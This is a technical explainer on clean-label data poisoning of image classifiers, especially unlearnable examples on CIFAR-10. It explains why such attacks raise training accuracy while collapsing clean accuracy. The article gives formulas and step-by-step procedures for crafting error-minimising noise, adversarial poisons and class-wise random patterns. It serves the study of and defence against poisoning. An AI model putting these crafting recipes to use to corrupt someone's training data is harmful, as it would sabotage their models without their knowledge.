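# Why clean-label poisoning can raise training accuracy while lowering accuracy on clean data

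## Clean-label poisoning and the three accuracies that measure it

Clean-label poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone makes small changes to a model's training examples but leaves every label correct. For example, an attacker might add a faint pattern to a photograph of a frog, which still looks like a frog and is still labeled "frog". Some of these attacks cause image classifiers, the models that sort pictures into categories, to fit their training pictures almost perfectly but fail on ordinary pictures of the same things.

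In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) added such patterns to the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and trained a common neural network, ResNet-18, on the result. Its accuracy on the training images quickly reached 100%, but its accuracy on unaltered photographs was about 10%, no better than guessing. For comparison, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, measured 94.77% for a ResNet-18 trained on the original images.

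### Training, loss and accuracy

A classifier is a function with many adjustable parameters. It takes an image as a list of pixel values and gives each possible category, or class, a probability. In supervised training, every example comes with its right answer, the label, and a formula called the loss measures how far the model's output is from that label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. On a picture of a frog, the loss is about 0.1 if the model gives "frog" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives "frog" a probability of 0.1.

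Training is a search for the parameters with the smallest total loss. Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, write it in the standard way, where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the classifier with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ the loss:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

The computer takes a small batch of images, nudges each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch, and moves on to the next batch. The procedure includes no definition of a frog, so using any property of the input that helps predict the label will lower the loss. Researchers call such a property a feature. A feature can be an outline, a skin texture, or a pattern too faint for a person to see.

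Accuracy is a cruder measure than loss. It is the share of examples on which the model gives the correct class the highest probability, so loss can keep falling long after accuracy reaches 100%.

Most of the measurements in this field come from CIFAR-10. According to Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it holds 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels in colour, in ten classes that run from airplane to truck. Each pixel has three colour values, so one image is a list of 3,072 numbers. The test set has 1,000 images of each class, so a model that always predicts the same class scores 10%. The model in these experiments is usually ResNet-18, an eighteen-layer network that trains quickly on a single graphics card.

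### Correct labels and altered inputs

The simplest way to poison a training set is to supply examples with incorrect or altered labels, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls label flipping. However, anyone who looks at the data may notice the wrong labels. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) gives the example of a tweet full of hate speech that is labeled "no hate speech".

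A clean-label attack leaves no wrong labels for a reviewer to find. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for poisoned examples whose labels look right to an expert. NIST defines the attack as one in which the adversary controls the training examples but not their labels. An attacker can realistically get this control by leaving altered pictures on a website for a scraper to collect, or by submitting files to a malware-analysis service whose antivirus tools will label them. Labels that fit their examples make the attack harder to notice, but they also leave less room to mislead a model, and Kirci and Gursoy note that clean-label attacks are generally believed to be harder to carry out.

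Clean-label attacks can have different goals, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by goal. A targeted attack is meant to make the model misclassify one chosen input, for instance so that a face recognition system mistakes a particular person for someone else. A backdoor attack installs a trigger, such as a small patch, and the model misclassifies any input that contains it. An availability attack lowers the model's overall accuracy to make it useless.

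The gap between training accuracy and clean accuracy is characteristic of availability attacks. A targeted or backdoor attack succeeds only if the victim deploys the model, so the attacker wants to keep the model's clean accuracy high.

### Who alters the data

Someone may have a good reason to mount an availability attack. Huang and colleagues had in mind people who post selfies but do not want a company to train a commercial model on the photos. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) mentions a private company that collected more than three billion face images without asking anyone. Feng and colleagues imagine an organisation that releases internal data for peer assessment or academic research but does not want the recipient to build a working model from it.

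Because of this protective purpose, Huang and colleagues call the person who alters the images the defender. Zhu and colleagues call the same person the attacker and whoever trains the model the victim, as do other papers on poisoning.

In the setting that Huang and colleagues describe, the attackers are data owners who can alter their own images only once, before release. They do not see the rest of the training set, and they cannot influence the training or choose the network. They have to compute the alterations on a model of their own, the crafting model, and hope that the alterations also work on the victim model, which may have a different design. Huang and colleagues tested whether they do by crafting alterations on a ResNet-18 and then training four different networks on the altered images.

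The effect of clean-label poisoning depends heavily on how much of the training set the attacker controls. The strong results come from training sets that are altered throughout, which are called unlearnable examples. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation (2025)* reports that training on the original CIFAR-10 images gave 95.12% test accuracy. Accuracy fell to 28.12% when a recent attack was applied to every training image, but only to 69.68% when it was applied to half of them, presumably because the model could still learn from the other 25,000. An organisation can easily alter every image in a dataset it releases, but a single person whose selfies end up among millions of other people's controls too little of the data to have much effect on the model's overall accuracy.

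### How large the changes may be

The attacker adds to each image $x_i$ a perturbation $\delta_i$, which is a list of small positive and negative numbers, one for each pixel value. A limit keeps the change out of sight:

$$\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The left-hand side is the largest change to any single value in the image, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so each value may go up or down by at most eight steps. Huang and colleagues adopted this figure because earlier research on adversarial noise had treated changes below it as invisible to people. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker can change all 3,072 values by the full amount at once.

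Some experiments allow larger changes. Feng and colleagues stayed close to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 but allowed changes of 0.3, or about 76 steps, on handwritten digits. An attentive person could see a change of that size. The labels are still clean, since a 7 with a grey haze over it is still a 7, but the claim that nobody would notice the changes is weaker.

Perturbations can be class-wise or sample-wise. A class-wise perturbation adds the same pattern to every image of a class, so poisoning CIFAR-10 takes ten patterns. The altered image is $x_i + \delta_{y_i}$, where the pattern depends only on the label $y_i$. With sample-wise perturbations, the altered image is $x_i + \delta_i$, and each of the 50,000 images gets its own pattern. Class-wise patterns are easier to produce but also easier to expose. Yu and colleagues point out that a victim who gets the original of a single poisoned image could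 work out the pattern and remove it from every other image that carries it.

### The attacker's two-level objective

An availability attacker wants perturbations that do the most damage to whatever model the victim ends up with. Yu and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem with a second one inside it:

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(f^*(x), y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad f^* \in \arg\min_f \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i+\delta_i), y_i)$$

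with every $\delta_i$ inside the budget. The right-hand part is the victim's ordinary training, the same search for the smallest loss as before, except that the images now carry perturbations. It produces $f^*$, the model that best fits the perturbed data. The left-hand part is the attacker's goal: the average loss of that same $f^*$ on clean data from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ should be as high as possible. So the attacker picks the perturbations, the victim fits a model to the result, and the attacker does well if this best-fitting model does badly on clean images.

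Each candidate set of perturbations has its own $f^*$, so the attacker would in principle have to train a network from start to finish to evaluate each candidate. Yu and colleagues say that solving the problem directly is intractable for deep networks, and practical attacks use approximations instead.

*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression (2026)* applies the same structure outside image classification, to a much simpler kind of model. Its attacker injects extra data points instead of altering existing ones. The attacker's level again uses only clean data, and the training level uses the contaminated set.

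The formula requires $f^*$ to fit the perturbed data better than any other model would, but that best fit could still be poor. An attacker could in principle succeed by making the images hard to fit, which would lower training accuracy along with clean accuracy. High training accuracy is therefore a property of particular attacks, and it has to be measured. The perturbations in the ResNet-18 case of Zhu and colleagues come from a different method, which lowers the training loss directly and has no term for clean data.

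### Three accuracies, two of them visible to the victim

Training accuracy is the share of training images, perturbations included, that a model classifies correctly. Clean accuracy is the share of unseen, unperturbed images that it classifies correctly, and papers usually report it as test accuracy. How far clean accuracy falls depends on the attack. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations (2026)* reports 12.34% on CIFAR-10, which is close to chance, while the 28.12% cited earlier is well above chance.

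The third measure, poisoned validation accuracy, is easy to confuse with clean accuracy. It is accuracy on images that the model did not train on but that carry the same kind of perturbation as the training set. For Zhu and colleagues' ResNet-18, it was 99.99%.

That number explains why a competent victim can miss the attack. Engineers know that a network can memorise its training images, so they do not rely on training accuracy. They set some of the data aside before training, as a validation set, and check the finished model on it. A model that had merely memorised its training images would do much worse on the validation set, and the gap would give it away. But a victim who received the whole dataset from the attacker will cut the validation set from the same poisoned data. The check then gives 99.99% against 100%, and by the usual standards the training has gone extremely well. (Researchers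 disagree on whether to call this failure overfitting, the usual word for a model that fits its training data and little else.)

The validation check is sound if the training data and the data the model is later used on come from the same distribution, an assumption that Huang and colleagues single out. Poisoned validation images come from the same distribution as the poisoned training images, and the model's accuracy carries over to them. Ordinary photographs come from a different distribution because nobody has added a pattern to them.

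NIST writes that availability attacks are usually detectable with standard performance metrics because they degrade a model so badly. This is correct for a victim who has some clean data. A hundred labelled photographs from a source the attacker never touched would be enough, since a healthy classifier would get about 95 right and the poisoned ResNet-18 about ten. A victim with only the poisoned dataset can compute training accuracy and poisoned validation accuracy, but won't learn the clean accuracy until the model is in use.

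### Cows and grass

Models can pass validation and fail in use even without an attacker. Yu and colleagues cite research by Beery and others on a classifier that failed to recognise cows without grass in the background. Most photographs of cows show them in a pasture, so green ground predicts the label "cow" well during training, and a model that relies on it achieves a low loss. The same model fails when the cow is on a beach. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature, like the grass, that predicts the label in the training data but not where people use the model.

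Validation doesn't help if the validation photographs come from the same pastures, because they contain the grass too. Clean-label poisoning works the same way, with a pattern planted by the attacker in place of the grass. The pattern predicts the label on every perturbed image, including images the model didn't train on, but is missing from clean images.

The comparison has a limit, which Yu and colleagues also raise. Grass is large and visible, and it got into the photographs by accident. An attacker adds a planted feature deliberately, changing each pixel value by only a few steps, and the frog in the image is still recognisable.

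## When training accuracy rises and when it only rises sooner

A training accuracy of 100% on poisoned images is unremarkable because large networks fit clean images almost equally well. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks on the unaltered CIFAR-10 images. A small version of Inception, a network design from Google, classified every training image correctly. AlexNet, an older design, got at least 99.82% right, and a plain network with a single hidden layer got 99.80%. Poisoning could raise these training accuracies by at most 0.2 percentage points.

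### The ceiling

Large networks fit their training images because they have more than enough parameters to do so. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can produce any chosen output on each of $n$ inputs of $d$ numbers each. That comes to about 103,000 weights for the CIFAR-10 training set, and the small Inception network has about 1.65 million.

*MetaPoison* (2020) describes a targeted clean-label attack. Its models reached the ceiling of 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 after about 50 epochs (passes through the training set), and the training curves looked the same with or without poison.

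Training accuracy has more room to rise on harder datasets such as ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues found that a larger Inception network reached 92.18% training accuracy with the usual measures against memorisation, such as random changes to the images, and 99.53% without them. With those measures on, training accuracy could therefore rise by almost eight points, but Zhang and colleagues were not studying poisoning and did not test whether an attack would raise it.

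The obvious test is to train the same deep network on clean and on poisoned images under identical settings and compare the final training accuracies. No published table seems to do this for ordinary training. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) reports training accuracies of 99.9% and 100% for two kinds of poisoned CIFAR-10 images, but no figure for clean images beside them.

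Error-minimising noise is a poison that the attacker optimises to lower the training loss on the image that carries it. A ResNet-18 had a much lower training loss on images with this noise than on clean ones. The poisoned images were therefore easier to fit, but accuracy is a poor measure of this because it cannot exceed 100%.

### A deep network with room to rise

Adversarial training makes fitting harder, and Wang and colleagues plot clean and poisoned runs together for this setting. Each training step alters the images by up to 8/255 per pixel value to raise the model's loss, then updates the parameters on the altered images. Engineers use this to make models resistant to hostile inputs. A ResNet-18 trained this way does not come close to fitting clean CIFAR-10 perfectly.

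Wang and colleagues compared clean images with three poisons: error-minimising noise; adversarial perturbations, which an attacker optimises to make an already trained model give a wrong answer; and ADVIN, a poison of their own. The training accuracies below are approximate and are measured on the images as altered during training, so clean accuracy can be higher.

| Training images | Training accuracy | Clean accuracy |
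|---|---|---|
| Clean | about 70% | 85.14% |
| Error-minimising noise | about 80% | 73.42% |
| Adversarial perturbations | about 60% | 78.83% |
| ADVIN | over 95% | 56.52% |

With ADVIN, training accuracy rose by about 25 points and clean accuracy fell by almost 29. The deep network reached a higher training accuracy, rather than just reaching the same accuracy sooner. Not every poison has this effect, since adversarial perturbations lowered both accuracies. The perturbation budget was 32/255, four times the usual one, so these figures are little evidence of what an attacker could achieve against adversarial training with fainter patterns.

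### Linear and two-layer models

The largest rises occur in models that fit clean images badly. For each class, a linear classifier multiplies every pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, then picks the class with the highest score. It has no hidden layers to combine pixels into shapes. Zhu and colleagues found that a linear network could fit only 46.53% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images.

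They then added a class-wise random pattern to the images. For each class, a coin flip decided whether each pixel value went up or down by 8/255. They used the ten patterns as the weights of a classifier, so they did not need to train one. This classifier got 49,963 of the 50,000 poisoned images right, or 99.93%.

The arithmetic is simple. The score for a class is the sum of the products of the image's values and that class's pattern. Where the pattern meets itself, every product is positive, and the total is

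$$3072 \times \left(\tfrac{8}{255}\right)^2 \approx 3.0$$

Two different random patterns agree in about half of their positions, so their products nearly cancel and the total is typically within 0.1 of zero. The photograph underneath also contributes to each score, but the coin flips give its values random signs, and what remains is usually well below 3. The correct class therefore tends to win, even though each pixel value has moved by only eight steps. (Zhu and colleagues also prove a theorem about when such a classifier exists.)

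Most other perturbations have a similar effect on simple models that Zhu and colleagues trained in the ordinary way, but not all of them do:

| CIFAR-10 training images | Linear model | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.53% | 57.33% |
| Class-wise random patterns | 100.0% | 99.13% |
| Sample-wise error-minimising noise | 99.99% | 99.77% |
| Adversarial perturbations | 82.48% | 97.52% |
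| Autoregressive noise | 46.96% | 96.75% |
| Contrastive poisoning | 47.49% | 56.87% |

Autoregressive noise, in which each value depends on its neighbours, does not raise the linear model's training accuracy but raises the two-layer network's by 39 points. Contrastive poisoning, an attack on networks that learn without labels, raises neither. Autoregressive noise still lowered a ResNet-18's final accuracy on clean data to 17.18%, so an attack can succeed without raising a linear model's training accuracy.

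The rise grows with the perturbation budget. With sample-wise error-minimising noise, a budget of one brightness step per pixel value raised the linear fit from 46.53% to 76.63%. Two steps gave 93.15%, and four steps, half the usual budget, gave 99.87%.

Zhu and colleagues' two-layer network reached only 57.33%, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of model, a network with one hidden layer, to fit at least 99.80% of clean CIFAR-10. Size can't explain the difference, since Zhu and colleagues used the wider hidden layer. The likely reason is data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped or flipped versions of each image. Zhu and colleagues normally augment their data, and Zhang and colleagues did not do so for this network. If so, the two-layer network's accuracy is low because of how it was trained, and poisoning raises the accuracy the network reaches within a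 fixed number of epochs, not its capacity to fit the data.

Augmentation can also remove the rise in training accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues added random resizing, colour changes and greyscale conversion, the two-layer network reached 27.41% on clean images and 27.28% on images with error-minimising noise. One class-wise pattern of sixteen coloured blocks still gave a small advantage, at 35.20%.

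### Fitting the same images sooner

In a deep network under ordinary training, the clearest difference is in how fast accuracy rises. *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) offers the best comparison. It combined equal numbers of poisoned and clean images in one dataset, trained a classifier on a random half, and tested it on the rest after every epoch. For two of the attacks, accuracy on unseen poisoned images approached 100% within a handful of epochs, while accuracy on the clean ones climbed slowly. Because one network learned from both kinds of image at once, differences in training settings can't explain the gap.

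Zhu and colleagues trained separate ResNet-18 networks on clean and poisoned CIFAR-10, using initial learning rates of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. At 0.01 and 0.001, training accuracy on poisoned images rose rapidly to 100%, while clean accuracy either stayed low or rose a little and then fell. In the networks trained on clean images, the two accuracies rose together.

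At a learning rate of 0.0001, the updates were too small for the network to learn the clean images properly, and training did not converge. On poisoned images, the network still reached 100% training accuracy at the same rate. Final training accuracy was therefore higher with poisoning, but this was because clean training had not finished. At an ordinary learning rate, the clean run would have caught up.

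### The brief peak in clean accuracy

With the small learning rate, clean accuracy on the poisoned runs also peaked much higher before it fell. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes this rise and fall for a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10. During the first few epochs, training accuracy and clean accuracy rose together, so the network was learning something about the pictures themselves. After the third epoch, training accuracy jumped and clean accuracy dropped sharply.

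Some poisoned runs have no meaningful peak in clean accuracy. *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) reports that training accuracy climbed steadily to 100% while accuracy on clean images barely improved at any point. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) also found that clean accuracy stayed low throughout training when networks started from random parameters.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the networks learn something useful and then quickly forget it, but "forget" may be too strong for some attacks. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) reweighted the features of networks trained on poisoned data to test whether any were still useful on clean images. For several attacks, the reweighted networks did well, which means the image features had survived training and the final layer was using them poorly. "Forget" is more accurate for error-minimising noise, where the best result was 34.09%,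 nearly two points worse than with the features of a randomly initialised network.

### Learning speed and early stopping

If a network learns about the pictures before it relies on the perturbation, a perturbation that it learns faster should leave it less time to learn about the pictures. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* by training a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on each of 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. Some versions used error-minimising noise or adversarial perturbations, and others used random patterns of coloured blocks or smooth waves.

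Among the poisons tested, those whose training loss first fell below 0.5 at an earlier epoch had lower peak clean accuracy over the whole run. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.61 on the correct class.

The measure of speed is coarse. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues call the threshold arbitrary, and nearly 85% of the poisons crossed it by epoch 10, so most of the comparison is between poisons that crossed only a few epochs apart. Some of the 25 poisons also barely worked. For example, one that only shifted the images' colours left clean accuracy at 86.93%. A network presumably learns such images about as slowly and as well as it learns clean ones, so part of the correlation may just reflect the difference between failed and successful attacks.

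The block patterns also complicate the rule, because something about the pattern itself seems to matter as well as the speed of learning. Patterns with more blocks were generally learned faster, but the lowest peak in clean accuracy, 24.51%, came from a pattern with only four. With 1,024 blocks, one for each pixel, clean accuracy peaked at 66.58% and ended at 11.64%.

Clean accuracy can fall far below its peak by the end of training. With one set of adversarial perturbations, it reached 57.3% at epoch 8 but ended at 8.15%, slightly worse than guessing. Early stopping, which means keeping the version of the model that did best on validation data instead of the last one, would have recovered only part of the loss, since a ResNet-18 trained on clean images gets about 95% right.

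Lower learning rates can also raise clean accuracy. Zhu and colleagues looked for the highest clean accuracy that a ResNet-18 reached at any epoch under any of four learning rates. It was 79.30% for class-wise random patterns, compared with 11.02% at the end of an ordinary run, and 40.80% for sample-wise error-minimising noise, compared with 10.09%.

Early stopping is a less reliable defence than Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest if the victim has only the poisoned dataset. They call it a passive defence because engineers already pick the best model by validation accuracy and need not suspect an attack. But the peaks in their study were measured on clean images. Accuracy on poisoned validation images rises with training accuracy and stays high, so a victim who relied on it would pick a late epoch, when the model is at its worst. The victim would need some clean images to know to stop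 at epoch 8.

### Wrong labels slow training down

Changing the labels slows training instead of speeding it up. Zhang and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one and retrained the same networks with the same settings. Inception still reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was about 10%. Those two figures alone would not distinguish this result from a successful clean-label attack.

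With random labels, the loss took longer to start falling, and the time to a full fit grew with the share of wrong labels. Training slowed by only a small constant factor, but clean-label poisoning has the opposite effect and speeds it up. Wrong labels could also lower the final training accuracy when a network had little spare capacity. On ImageNet without measures against memorisation, training accuracy was 95.20% with random labels and 99.53% with the true ones. AlexNet trained with a penalty on large weights failed to fit randomly labelled CIFAR-10 at all.

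Wrong labels slow training because they don't match the images. If one frog is labeled "truck" and the next "ship", an update that lowers the loss on the first tends to raise it on the second. No feature that the frogs share predicts their labels, so the network has to fit them one at a time over many passes through the data. In a clean-label attack, the frog's shape and the planted feature both predict the label "frog", so an update that strengthens the response to the planted feature lowers the loss on thousands of images at once.

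*Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) explains the slowdown mathematically for wide two-layer networks. Training is fast when the labels align with the main directions of similarity among the inputs, and on CIFAR images true labels align with them far more than random labels do. The paper does not cover poisoning, but a pattern that makes all the frogs more alike, and less like the trucks, should speed up training for the same reason.

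### Where the rise is real

Poisoning raises final training accuracy only when the same model, trained with the same settings on clean data, would fail to fit some of the images. On CIFAR-10, this happens in linear models and in two-layer networks trained with ordinary augmentation, for most but not all perturbations. It also happens with some strong perturbations in a ResNet-18 under adversarial training, and in a ResNet-18 whose learning rate is too low to fit clean images in 100 epochs. A large network trained normally to the end reaches about 100% training accuracy with or without poisoning, but poisoning makes its training loss fall faster and its training accuracy reach that level in fewer epochs.

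## How the perturbations are made

Two early papers, both from 2021, make the perturbations in opposite ways. Huang and colleagues perturb each training image to lower the loss on it, while Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, perturb it to raise the loss. A network trained on either kind of image fits its training set almost perfectly but fails on clean images.

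### Changing the image instead of the network

Both methods rely on projected gradient descent, a standard way of altering an image to change a network's loss on it. In ordinary training, the images stay fixed and the computer adjusts the parameters. Here the parameters stay fixed and the computer adjusts the pixel values. For each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, it works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every value one small step in the useful direction and repeats. Huang and colleagues write a step that lowers the loss as

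$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x'_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(f'(x'_t), y))\big)$$

Here $x'_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ is its correct label and $f'$ is the crafting model. The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ gives how strongly the loss responds to each pixel value. Taking the sign keeps only the direction, so every value moves by the same amount $\alpha$. If a value is then further from the original than the perturbation budget allows, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves it back to the limit.

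Huang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to a tenth of their 8/255 budget, or 0.8 of a brightness step. Twenty such moves are just enough to take a value from one end of its permitted range to the other. Replacing the minus sign with a plus raises the loss and produces an adversarial perturbation.

### Error-minimising noise

Huang and colleagues look for noise that makes the training images as easy as possible to fit. Their objective has two minimisations, one inside the other:

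$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \ell(f'_\theta(x_i + \delta_i), y_i)$$

The inner minimisation chooses the noise $\delta_i$ for each image, and the outer one trains the crafting model to reduce the same loss. Adversarial training has the same form, except that its inner step maximises the loss. Here, both steps directly improve the fit to the poisoned images. The failure on clean images is a side effect, since the formula has no term for clean data.

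The procedure for sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10 alternates between the two:

1. Train the crafting model, a ResNet-18, on ten batches of images with their current noise added.
2. Hold the model still, go through the whole training set, and give each image's noise twenty gradient steps.
3. Measure the model's error rate on the noisy images. Stop if it is below 1%, and otherwise return to step 1.

The attacker stops perturbing the images and releases them only when at least one network classifies more than 99% of them correctly. The method therefore requires high training accuracy on the network used to craft the perturbations, but whether a new network will fit the images as well still has to be tested.

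Ten batches is a small fraction of one pass through the data. Huang and colleagues keep these bursts of training short because they found that effective noise depends on it. This is probably because a fully trained model already has near-zero loss on its training images, which leaves the noise little to reduce.

Fitting the noise to one fixed network, without the alternation, would prove little, as Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) show in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* They studied a different attack, in which someone perturbs test images to make a bad model look good. A ResNet-18 trained on data with 90% noisy labels classified 9.8% of clean images correctly, and 100% after noise that lowered its loss was added to the images. Accuracy for a simple, untrained fully connected network with random parameters rose from 8.56% to 99.56%.

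Noise can be fitted to almost any network's parameters so that the network gives the right answers. A victim model starts from different random parameters, so noise made for one untrained network would presumably have little effect on it. The alternating procedure trains the crafting model on data with the current noise, then updates the noise to fit the trained model. This should favour patterns that networks learn easily from any starting parameters.

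For class-wise noise, the attacker keeps one pattern per class and updates it by a single step on each image of that class in turn. Taking only one step per image keeps the pattern from fitting any particular image. A fifth of the training images is enough to compute the ten patterns, and the attacker stops at a looser threshold, a 10% error rate. On CIFAR-10, this takes about 10% of the time needed to train a model normally, compared with about 60% for sample-wise noise.

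### Clean accuracy after training on the noise

The table gives the clean accuracy of Huang and colleagues' four victim models on CIFAR-10, with a separate clean baseline for each form of noise.

| Victim model | Clean training | Sample-wise noise | Clean training | Class-wise noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 91.27% | 29.00% | 91.57% | 16.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.77% | 19.93% | 94.95% | 16.42% |
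| ResNet-50 | 94.42% | 18.89% | 94.37% | 13.45% |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.04% | 20.25% | 95.12% | 14.71% |

The noise works on networks with different designs, so it does not depend on quirks of the model used to make it. Class-wise noise lowers clean accuracy more than sample-wise noise, and the difference is larger on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 had 14.81% clean accuracy with sample-wise noise and 3.95% with class-wise noise.

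The noise can be computed on different images from the ones it is added to. Huang and colleagues computed class-wise noise on ImageNet photographs, matched each CIFAR-10 class to a similar ImageNet class (frogs to tailed frogs, horses to zebras), and added the noise to the CIFAR-10 images. Three networks trained on these images all fell to around 10% accuracy on clean data.

### Random noise as a comparison

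Most of this damage comes from the optimisation, since random noise of the same size has little effect when each image gets its own. Fowl and colleagues measured 90.52% clean accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained with such noise, against 94.56% without it. The random values have no connection to the labels, so a network gains nothing by learning them.

However, the attack works if all the images of a class share one random pattern. The noise is as faint and random as before, but it now identifies the class. Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the coin-flip patterns described earlier, which were not optimised to raise or lower any loss. The model classified every poisoned validation image correctly but only 10.46% of clean images.

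Class-wise random noise is a less reliable poison than error-minimising noise, though. It takes effect late, and Huang and colleagues found that a victim could get around it by stopping at about epoch 15. It also depends on the victim model. Zhu and colleagues measured these clean accuracies after 100 epochs on CIFAR-10:

| Victim model | Class-wise random noise | Class-wise error-minimising noise | Sample-wise error-minimising noise |
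|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 10.32% | 10.00% | 9.43% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.02% | 10.01% | 10.09% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.63% | 11.61% | 10.05% |
| ViT | 55.71% | 26.22% | 10.35% |

DenseNet-121 learned to recognise the pictures despite the random patterns. ViT, a network that processes an image as a series of patches, did too, but to a lesser extent. Sample-wise error-minimising noise reduced every network in the table to about chance accuracy. On CIFAR-100, even a ResNet-18 kept 53.59% clean accuracy with class-wise random noise, compared with 0.75% with class-wise error-minimising noise. A link between pattern and label can be enough for an attack, but optimising the pattern makes the attack work on many more networks and datasets.

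Zhu and colleagues reported 10.09% for a ResNet-18 with sample-wise noise, which is also well below Huang and colleagues' 19.93%. The two groups used different numbers of epochs and learning rates, and gaps of this size between papers are common, so small differences between attacks in a single table deserve little weight.

### The "nothing to learn" account

Huang and colleagues explain their noise by saying that it tricks a model into believing there is "nothing" to learn from an image. The idea comes from how training uses the loss. A network computes a score $z_k$ for each class $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$. For cross-entropy, the loss responds to each score by

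$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]$$

where the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Every parameter update from an image passes through these differences. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.1, the difference for that class is −0.9 and the image has a strong influence on the parameters. At a probability of 0.99 it is −0.01, and the image barely changes anything. An image whose loss is already near zero therefore contributes almost nothing to training.

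This describes the crafting model at the end of the procedure, not a victim at the start of training. A new ten-class network gives each class a probability of about 0.1, whatever noise the images carry, so its loss is about 2.3 and its updates are large. The victim's training accuracy climbs to 100%, and so does its accuracy on poisoned images it has never seen. If there were nothing to learn, it would stay close to its random starting point and get about 10% of its training images right. Fowl and colleagues make a similar objection. They set out to check that their victims do train, and contrast this with the aim of stopping a network from training on the poisoned data.

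The victim network learns the noise, which Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* by shuffling the perturbations, so that a picture of a ship might carry the noise made for a frog. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the class the noise was made for, not the class of the picture. Networks trained on error-minimising noise reached relatively high accuracy by this measure.

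Huang and colleagues have similar evidence. They added the class-wise noise of a randomly chosen wrong class to clean test images and counted how often the network predicted that class. It did so roughly three times out of four when at least 80% of the training images had carried error-minimising noise. They ran this test to compare their method with backdoor attacks, but it also shows that the network had learned to associate each noise pattern with its class.

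They do accept this explanation for class-wise noise, where the pattern and the label obviously go together, and they even give a strong correlation between noise and labels as the goal in their problem statement. They apply the "nothing to learn" explanation only to sample-wise noise. They argue that this noise has no explicit correlation with the label because it differs for every image, and that the model ignores the images because their error is low.

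Even when each of fifty thousand images gets a different perturbation, the perturbations within a class can have something in common. Yu and colleagues found that a linear classifier could sort the perturbations of four leading attacks almost perfectly. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* repeated the test for sample-wise error-minimising noise by subtracting the clean image from each poisoned one and training a linear classifier on the difference. It got 100% of the labels right, compared with 53.88% when the same test was run on the clean images. Sample-wise noise therefore carries the label too, although this isn't visible from a few examples.

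More accurately, there is soon nothing *left* to learn. The victim model starts with a high loss, then brings it close to zero by using the noise to predict the labels. After that, the formula above applies, and the frog underneath the noise has little further influence on the parameters.

### Adversarial perturbations

Fowl and colleagues start from a crafting model that they have already trained on clean images, and they never update it. With $\theta^*$ for its fixed parameters, they look for the perturbations that make it do as badly as possible:

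$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_{\theta^*}(x_i + \delta_i), y_i)$$

This is how researchers usually make adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool a trained model. Fowl and colleagues keep the original, correct labels on these examples and use them to train a new model.

In a second version, the attacker also decides which mistake the crafting model should make. A rule $g$ assigns each class a different, wrong class, and the perturbations lower the loss for that wrong label:

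$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_{\theta^*}(x_i + \delta_i), g(y_i))$$

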